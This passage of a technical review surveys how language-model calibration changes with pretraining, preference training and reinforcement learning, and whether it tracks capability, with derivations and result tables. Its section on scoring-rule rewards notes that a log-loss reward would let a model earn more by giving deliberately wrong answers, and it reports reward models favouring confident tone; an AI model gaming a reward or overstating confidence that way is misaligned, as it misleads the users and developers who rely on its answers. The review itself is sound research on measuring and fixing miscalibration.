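How easily a model can learn an adjustment depends on how it writes its answers. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of its first word, even though such an answer could open with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". This requires the model to predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer, however it is worded, but not to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can make these predictions at every point in the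 text, the adjustment takes only a small extra computation. They fully prove only the link between calibration and loss, and the other steps rest on proofs of weaker statements. Their argument also covers only questions that resemble the training text, so they would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for a cruder measure of calibration. It rescales the probability of every text that the model rates above a single threshold, and shows that the slope of the loss equals the difference between how often the model's own output exceeds that threshold and how often the training text does. It also shows that a calibrated base model must make mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the model should get at least about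 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Testing the argument

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise log loss, or when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions in a few words, in a sentence, or with written reasoning. The team sampled 50 answers to each question.

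Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Many post-trained models were not, and they were typically overconfident. One Mistral-7B model was first fine-tuned on example answers, which uses log loss as pretraining does, and then trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It was less well calibrated after DPO than it had been as a base model or after fine-tuning.

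Reasoning made models poorly calibrated on the maths problems, but it made base models underconfident. On school maths, their most common final answer was almost always right, yet it often accounted for only a weak plurality of the samples. Correcting this would require a temperature below 1. Post-trained models that reasoned were mostly underconfident on school maths and overconfident on harder competition problems, so no single temperature would correct both.

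The researchers also tested this condition directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to state the distribution of the model's final answers immediately, without writing them out. Models whose add-ons did this better were also better calibrated, across all three answer styles.

### How one temperature can undo preference training

Training on human preferences usually rewards a model for answers that score well and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as a tilt of the starting distribution towards high-reward answers. For a starting distribution π₀, a reward r and a penalty of strength b, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

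(average of r under π) − b × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r and substituting turns the objective into

b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π*).

The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Now suppose the reward rises with the log-probability of an answer under the starting model, with slope a. Then exp(r/b) is proportional to π₀ raised to the power a/b, and

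π* ∝ π₀^(1 + a/b).

Temperature scaling raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so T = 1 + a/b restores the starting distribution exactly. If a is 1.5 times b, T is 2.5, the value that worked for Kadavath and colleagues. Training then raises a confidence of 0.8 to 0.97 and one of 0.6 to 0.73, and dividing the logits by 2.5 restores both.

Some evidence suggests that rewards rise with log-probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. That finding concerns whole responses, so applying it to the letters of a multiple-choice test is an extrapolation. The derivation also assumes that training reaches its optimum, and it gives an exact fix only when the answer is a single token.

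Developers partly want sharpening, because it makes sampled answers more accurate. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.8 on two-option questions and samples its answers, it is right 68% of the time, because it sometimes gives its second choice. After the sharpening above, it is right 78% of the time, although it has learned nothing new. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that sharpening a 3-billion-parameter model while it answers can rival the accuracy of reinforcement learning with a task reward, but that training the model on sharpening alone was highly unstable.

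### What the temperature leaves behind

A real reward also depends on other things. Write r = a log π₀ + s, where s is everything that doesn't follow the starting model's log-probability. The optimum becomes

π* ∝ π₀^(1 + a/b) × exp(s/b)

and the same temperature turns it into

π₀ × exp(s/(a + b)).

The temperature shrinks the extra term but can't remove it unless s is the same for every option. If b = 0.1, a = 0.15 and the reward gives option A an undeserved bonus of 0.1, the log-odds of A are still 0.4 too high after scaling with T = 2.5. A starting probability of 0.8 for A becomes 0.86, which is overconfident, while a starting probability of 0.8 for the other option becomes 0.73, which is underconfident. If the starting model gave A 0.45, the scaled model switches its answer to A.

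The extra term can also raise accuracy if the reward favours correct answers to which the starting model gave low probability. The starting model's confidence is then no longer the right target.

A less welcome extra term rewards a confident tone. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, could learn to score confident phrasing highly if such phrasing goes together with correct answers in the base model's text. The term drops out of the formula when the answer is a single letter, because every option has the same tone, but it matters for stated confidence, where tone is what we measure. Suppose a model would write "70%" with probability 0.7 and "90%" with probability 0.3, and the reward adds a bonus of 3b for the higher number. The trained model writes "90%"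 about nine times in ten. It would do so even more often on easier questions, so the number carries little information about any particular question, and rescaling it doesn't restore the difference between easy and hard ones.

### Comparing base and post-trained models

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training, in two plots of confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues note in reprinting the plots, but the model was clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

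Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their base versions on the MMLU exam. They also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. These are averages over the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
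|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, roughly tripling ECE. The chat template added another 2.7 points to ECE. This version of ECE counts the probabilities of all four options, so it isn't comparable with figures for the top answer alone. The increase varied greatly between models. With a plain prompt, post-training raised ECE from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B.

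The same study found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. The researchers showed each model a question and a possible answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. Confidence averaged 0.16 higher for answers in the assistant's turn when measured by the probability of "true", and 0.27 higher when the model chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Temperature can't correct this shift because it raises confidence even where the model leans towards "false", whereas sharpening would lower it there. Moving the answer into the user's turn reduces the shift without any training.

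### How much of the damage is sharpening

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that post-training often changes a model's top answer, which sharpening alone would never do. This matters for their method, which needs no labelled answers because it chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of its base model.

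When the two models disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer from the post-trained model's. Suppose post-training changes the answers to 20% of questions and raises accuracy on those questions from 30% to 60%. A post-trained model whose confidence matched that of a perfectly calibrated base model would be underconfident by 6 percentage points overall. Disagreements can also push the fitted temperature very high. If a question has two options and the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 50%, the temperature that brings the two models closest on that question is infinite.

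Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only to questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma 3 12B on the 57 MMLU subjects, this cut average ECE from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperatures fitted to labelled questions from each subject left an average ECE of 0.098, probably because there were few labelled questions per subject. As with Thermometer on the same exam, much of the remaining error is probably chance, so most of this model's miscalibration looks like sharpening. The method also works with an unrelated base model, and using Gemma 3 12B in that role cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

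*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for temperature scaling. It attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. The formula for the optimum shows how this happens. Reward models usually learn scores whose differences equal the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another. If 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, the odds are 1.5. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, training with b = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, and the trained model chooses the first answer 98% of the time.

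Xiao and colleagues compared scaling with one temperature to further fine-tuning on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested both on similar questions and on ARC-Challenge, which neither method had used. The table gives ECE before either fix, with one temperature, and after fine-tuning, in that order.

| Model | Similar questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 |
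| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 |

On similar questions, a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error, while fine-tuning removed 65% to 88% and also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the letters of the correct answers minimises log loss, as pre-training does, so the argument for why base models are calibrated applies to it too.

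The Llama result is weak evidence that temperature scaling can't correct the miscalibration caused by post-training. In the CALM study, a single temperature fitted to similar questions left the same model with an ECE of only 0.022. The two studies used different questions and fitted the temperature differently, and one of those differences seems to matter more here than the form the miscalibration takes.

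Xiao and colleagues also define a critical accuracy, the highest that a model of a given kind can reach with zero calibration error. They place most preference-trained models below it, in a "calibratable" regime where calibration can be restored without losing accuracy, whereas some error must remain in any model above it. When they fine-tuned more heavily, accuracy on similar questions rose to between 60% and 85%, but ECE was higher than with lighter fine-tuning, which they take as a sign that the models had passed the critical accuracy.

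The critical accuracy is better understood as a limit on what a particular training method achieves. It can't be a logical limit on calibrating confidence in the top answer, because a model of any accuracy can bring ECE to zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident answers. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. They also chose the worse answer much more often when it had high confidence and the better answer had low confidence.

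The effect on trained models is less clear. On a test of common-sense questions, models trained on preferences mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the versions before that training used a wider range. Leng and colleagues conclude that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, worsens calibration, but in their Llama3-8B results, ordinary PPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because it usually raised accuracy.

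The ordinary PPO runs did not include requests for a confidence score, so the bias had little chance to affect those scores. Adding these requests during training, with the same reward model, made the scores less informative. On science questions that Llama3-8B answered directly, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.65 after ordinary PPO and 0.50, the level of chance, after training with the requests, a loss that no temperature can repair.

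One of their remedies retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on better answers and to low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during training. It removes the stated confidence s, a number from 0 to 1, scores the bare answer, and compares that score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward is

r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

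so confidence pays only when an answer is better than usual. On the common-sense questions, this cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.046, while AUROC stayed at 0.58. The correction lowered confidence to about the right level but did not make it more informative, so a fitted rescaling might have achieved much the same.

### Rewards and grades that count only correct answers

Reasoning models usually learn from a simpler reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose option A is right on 70% of questions of some kind and B on the rest. A model that answers A with probability p earns

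0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

on average, so it earns most at p = 1. Log loss would have led it to p = 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: this reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so the trained model should be overconfident. A temperature may recover the lost differences while training is still on its way to this limit. Once every confidence is exactly 1, nothing remains to rescale.

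*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured this drift while training Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration worsened even though accuracy improved. Uniform sharpening also squeezes high confidences together, and temperature scaling would spread them out again, so the smaller variance alone doesn't show that information was lost.

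The training algorithm can cause overconfidence too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was used for Qwen3-8B, compares each sampled answer with others to the same question and divides the difference in reward by the spread of rewards within the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports experiments in which models were trained to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the models overconfident, while PPO and another algorithm left them well calibrated. Removing the division by the spread from GRPO fixed the overconfidence.

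Kalai and colleagues find the same incentive in the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, answering then earns on average

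p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p exceeds t. For a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points.

Temperature scaling doesn't stop a model from guessing, because it never changes which response is most probable. But if the option probabilities remain informative, a developer can use it to rescale them and then withhold any answer whose probability is below a threshold.

### Putting a proper scoring rule into the reward

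Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract the squared error of that number from the usual reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chosen answer has a probability p of being right, the best q is p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

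Replacing the squared error with log loss would break this second property. The best expected reward would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would score zero, so the model would earn more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer than one with an even chance of being right.

The model is Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts, with some of the necessary passages removed. The first four numeric columns show results on similar questions, and the last shows the average ECE on six other datasets.

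| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, so the good calibration of base models doesn't extend to numbers they write out. The correctness reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA by raising accuracy, but raised ECE on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

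The two middle rows describe the same answers from the same model. Its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, so no temperature could make it useful. Its token probabilities are about as badly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.72, so they are a reasonable candidate for rescaling. On maths, however, the token probabilities of a model trained with the correctness reward had an AUROC of only 0.52.

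Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the model's written analysis of uncertainty. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis. Asking the model trained without the term to write one lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

Several other projects use the same scoring rule. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward, and uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as at the end. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model to forecast events and uses the negative Brier score as the whole reward. This is safe because the model can't choose which event to predict, so it can't improve its score by picking an outcome it knows is wrong.

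For models that choose between fixed options, the rule can act on the probabilities directly. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open reimplementation of Jev, the commercial decision model, that samples an option during training. The reward is 1 minus the probability the model gave that option if it is right, and minus that probability if it is wrong. On average, each training step then follows half the negative gradient of the Brier score. When the correct answers are known, as they were for this system, minimising a proper score directly reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

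## Whether calibration error tracks capability

Studies disagree about whether more capable models are better calibrated, largely because they measure different things. The Brier score nearly always improves with accuracy. Calibration error alone is only weakly related to accuracy among open language models, and the relationship mostly disappears once each model has its own fitted temperature. When models state their confidence as a number, the relationship looks strong, mainly because accuracy varies much more between models than stated confidence does.

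### Correlations across open language models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which AI safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Falcon.

For most benchmarks, they combined each model's results on twelve capability tests into one score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this score and the safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means both rank the models in the same order, and −100% means the orders are opposite. For calibration, they used accuracy on the test questions instead of the capability score. They also reversed the error measures, so a positive correlation means more accurate models tend to be better calibrated.

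On the MMLU exam, accuracy had a correlation of 20.1% with RMS calibration error for chat models and 2.5% for base models. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low. Accuracy's correlation with the Brier score was 95.5% for chat models and 98.6% for base models. Results for image classifiers were similar, with correlations of 15.2% for RMS calibration error and 98.5% for the Brier score. For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% among the chat models.

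They repeated the analysis on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. They then fitted a temperature to each model and ran the analysis again.

| Models and questions | RMS error | RMS error, temperature fitted | Brier score | Brier score, temperature fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, MMLU | 2.5% | −35.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Base, PIQA | 31.9% | −11.1% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
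| Base, MedQA | 41.2% | 12.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Chat, MMLU | 20.1% | −8.2% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Chat, PIQA | 47.9% | −7.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Chat, MedQA | 38.6% | 31.0% | 83.4% | 96.7% |

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is the average of a(1 − a) over groups of answers with the same confidence, where a is the accuracy within a group. The refinement term usually varies far more than the calibration term between models of different accuracy.

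Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its RMS calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right 85% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 1. Its RMS calibration error is 0.15, but its Brier score is also 0.15, which is better than the first model's. Its higher accuracy lowers the refinement term by 0.1125, while its worse calibration adds only 0.0225.

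Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is misleading for comparing the calibration of different models, though it can work for comparing calibration methods on a single model. Fitting a temperature strengthens their point because it removes most of the score's calibration term and leaves almost only the refinement term. This probably explains why the correlation for chat models on MMLU rose from 95.5% to 99.9%.

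The link can break when accuracy is below 50%, because a(1 − a) then shrinks as accuracy falls. For example, when Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own answers were right, the Brier score on programming problems did not improve with model size. The small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could get a good score by judging nearly all of them wrong.

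### What a fitted temperature does to the correlation

Ren and colleagues write that temperature tuning did not significantly change their results. This holds for the Brier score, whose six correlations with capability were all above 96% after tuning. But all six correlations for RMS error fell, and four became negative. The average of the six went from 30% to −3%.

More accurate models were slightly better calibrated before temperature scaling, but accuracy had no consistent relation to the error that remained afterward. We would expect this if the more accurate models were less overconfident on average but otherwise no better calibrated, because a fitted temperature removes most of each model's average overconfidence.

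The evidence is too weak to show that more accurate models have a larger residual error. If accuracy and error were unrelated, a rank correlation across 26 models would fall between about −39% and 39% in 95% of cases. Two of the six correlations were outside that range before scaling, and none were afterwards. The true range is probably wider, because the models are not independent. For instance, eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

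### Larger image classifiers

Minderer and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with far more data, evaluating 180 image classifiers from 16 families on 79 datasets. They fitted each temperature on 10,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet and measured ECE on another 40,000.

Before scaling, several families overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error. After scaling, the families separated, and in most of them the larger networks then had slightly higher ECE, though they made fewer mistakes. In the Vision Transformer family, for example, one of the larger networks had a classification error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, against 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. In one family, ResNeXt-WSL, larger networks had both lower classification error and lower ECE.

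Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this pattern because, at these levels of accuracy, it inflates the ECE of less accurate networks more, which weakens the pattern. With enough bins, this extra noise can even reverse the trend.

On artificially corrupted images, the trend reversed for most families. Both kinds of error grew as the corruption became more severe, but more slowly for larger networks, so these ended up better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues corrected these predictions with temperatures fitted on clean photographs, so the comparison also tests how well each correction carries over to new conditions.

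A network's average confidence can hide how its calibration error changes with image corruption. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent networks were trained with label smoothing, which mixes a little uniform probability into the training labels, and were underconfident on clean photographs. Corruption pushes networks towards overconfidence, which at first cancelled the underconfidence, so their ECE could fall as the images got worse. After temperature scaling, their ECE rose with corruption, as it did in every other family.

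More training data did not consistently help or harm calibration. Minderer and colleagues trained one small network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and found a scaled ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Longer training made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Size and data could not fully explain the differences between model families, and the researchers suspect that network design matters most.

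They also asked which network to choose when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. In their test, a user could accept a prediction or take a fixed penalty for rejecting it. The more accurate network led to a lower total penalty in nearly all the cases they tried, at least when the user rejected no more than about 70% of predictions. The differences in ECE, often below 0.01, were too small to outweigh differences in accuracy of several percentage points.

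### Two arithmetic effects

Calibration error can fall as accuracy rises even if models become no better at judging their own answers. The clearest case is a model that is always certain. All its answers fall into one group with a confidence of 1, so

ECE = 1 − accuracy.

If a model is always certain, its RMS calibration error equals its error rate. If every model were like this, accuracy and calibration would have a correlation of exactly 100%, but every model would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

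If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Such a model that is right 95% of the time can have an ECE of at most 0.05.

The second effect appears when confidence stays about the same regardless of the model's accuracy. Suppose every model's confidence is 90% on every question. The ECE is then 0.60 for a model with 30% accuracy, 0.30 for one with 60% accuracy, and 0 for one with 90% accuracy. The table shows both effects, and what the best temperature would do to the model whose confidence is always 90%.

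| Accuracy | ECE if always certain | ECE if always 90% confident | The same after the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

One temperature per model removes the second effect completely when accuracy is above 50%. Below 50%, some of it remains because the scaled confidence can't fall below one half. Temperature scaling cannot change the first effect.

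Shen's eleven small open models came close to the second case, since their stated confidence stayed high whatever their size or accuracy.

### Stated confidence in large models

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, found that more accurate models were generally better calibrated. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, to state their confidence with each answer. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA and AIME (a mathematics competition).

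Their published figures allow a check for the second arithmetic effect. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals that sum. The last column below gives the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE, calculated from the same figures using Ren and colleagues' sign convention.

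| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 9% to 33% | 49% to 84% | 67% to 94% | 51% |
| MedQA | 75% to 92% | 3% to 14% | 86% to 97% | 84% |
| AIME | 5% to 85% | 6% to 85% | 61% to 100% | 84% |

The correlations for MedQA and AIME are far higher than those for RMS error among the open models, perhaps because weaker models were about as confident as stronger ones. The fourth column suggests this for AIME, where accuracy varied by 80 percentage points, but accuracy and ECE added up to between 81% and 100% for ten of the twelve models.

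Some differences between models were real, however. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right less often than Mistral Large (17.6% against 28.7%) but had a lower ECE (49.0% against 64.2%). DeepSeek-V3.2 was still very overconfident, but its average confidence was at most 67%, while Mistral Large's was probably about 93%.

Wu and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which gives more weight to confident mistakes. It imagines a user who accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and a rejected one earns nothing. Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives an answer with confidence s a score of

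s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A mistake at 90% confidence therefore scores −1.40, and one at 99% scores −3.62. Reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

Models with similar accuracy and ECE can differ greatly on BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had accuracies of 19.4% and 20.2% and ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%. Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave close to 100% confidence to more of its wrong answers. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities raised its BAS to −0.25.

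### Large models after rescaling

These are the most recent calibration errors in this report for large commercial models, but newer models have since overtaken all twelve. Wu and colleagues rescaled the stated confidence of five of the models on SimpleQA, using isotonic regression fitted on separate questions. Temperature scaling would have removed much less of the error, because these models answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly and most of their stated confidences would have stayed above 50%.

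| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | 1.8% | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 88.6% | 3.6% | 0.001 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 64.2% | 6.0% | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% | 0.024 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 0.026 |

Before rescaling, the two least accurate models had the highest ECE. Afterwards, ECE had no visible relationship to accuracy, though five models are too few to detect a modest trend.

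The last column suggests that little useful information was left. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy a would have a BAS of

a + (1 − a) × ln(1 − a)

on average, or 0.020 at Llama's accuracy. Llama's score after rescaling was 0.024. The recalibrated confidence was thus only slightly more useful than stating "19%" every time, and a user who rejected every answer would have scored zero.

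### Base models of different sizes

Base models are a better test of whether capability itself improves calibration, because post-training has not distorted their confidence. Kadavath and colleagues compared four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, trained the same way on the same amount of text. On the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench, both calibration and accuracy improved with size in almost every case.

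Comparing tasks instead of models showed no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE, even after adjusting accuracy for guessing. This can happen because a base model can spread its probability over the options when a question is hard, so its confidence is low when its accuracy is low, and low accuracy need not produce any calibration error.

By contrast, the stated confidence that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o hardly fell on harder tests. Its ECE was 3.5% on MedQA, where the model was right 91% of the time, but 70.5% on SimpleQA and 73.8% on AIME, where it was right 21% and 12% of the time. Whether calibration error follows accuracy across tasks therefore depends heavily on where the confidence comes from.

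Nakkiran and colleagues measured base models' confidence from sampled answers to open questions and found that larger models were no better calibrated. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much computing power or data went into a model. When base models answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy on any of the four datasets. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were usually well calibrated. In a separate test on school maths, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was an exception when it had to answer in full sentences.

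This agrees with their theory that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, not on how often those answers are right. A small model that can name few capitals can still be calibrated if its sampled answers differ on the others.

They point out that three earlier studies, including Kadavath's, did find that calibration improved with scale, but on multiple-choice questions. The format may explain the difference. To assign calibrated probabilities to the answer letters, a model must link each answer to its letter, and small models may do this poorly. Kadavath and colleagues found that format mattered even for large models. Replacing one option with "none of the above" sharply worsened the calibration of their 52-billion-parameter model, which was biased against choosing that option.

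In their plots for post-trained models and for models that reasoned before answering, Nakkiran and colleagues drew the line ECE = 1 − accuracy, which marks the highest calibration error an overconfident model can have. Among overconfident models, they saw little correlation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what this limit forces. They also saw little correlation among underconfident models, except that the error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, and they were unsure whether that pattern was robust.

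Discrimination improved more clearly with size. Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia questions to predict whether they would answer correctly, then tested these predictions on arithmetic, programming and passage completion. AUROC rose with model size on all three tasks, but calibration was often poor. On passage completion, the models gave almost every question a low chance of success. The larger models were better at ranking questions by difficulty but had not learned how difficult the new tasks were overall.

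### Size and confidence in medical image questions

The two arithmetic effects favour larger models only if confidence rises more slowly than accuracy. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) describe models whose confidence often rose at least as fast as their accuracy. They tested three families of models that answer questions about images, using three sets of questions about medical scans. They measured sampled-answer confidence from 20 answers to each question and calculated ECE with equal-mass bins.

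| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.226 |
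| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.293 |

Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in its family, separately for three groupings of the questions by type. Calibration improved in 8 of the 15 comparisons and worsened in 7, and the average ECE rose by 0.012. Steps from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters made almost no difference on average, while steps to more than 30 billion raised ECE by 0.022. The 15 comparisons are not independent, since they come from only five pairs of models.

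The result is mixed partly because larger models are not always more capable. InternVL3-38B was less accurate and worse calibrated than InternVL3-8B. In the two other families, every larger model was more accurate, but ECE rose in two of the three increases in size. From LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 34B, accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points and average confidence by 11.1. From Qwen3-VL-2B to 8B, accuracy rose by 4.3 points and confidence by 8.3. The larger models' repeated answers agreed more often, including when those answers were wrong.

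## Why overconfidence may worsen with scale

Researchers have proposed several reasons why larger models might be more overconfident. Training can keep raising a model's confidence after it has stopped making mistakes on its training data. More capable models are given harder tests, and some learn from a teacher that has already seen the answers. Errors can also build up as a model writes a long text. These effects are real, but there is little evidence that they make overconfidence grow with model size. The errors in long text actually make base models underconfident.

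### Training past perfect accuracy

Guo and colleagues trained ResNet image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, varying either the number of layers or the number of filters per layer. Adding layers or filters tended to reduce mistakes, but expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially. They could not show that size itself caused the increase.

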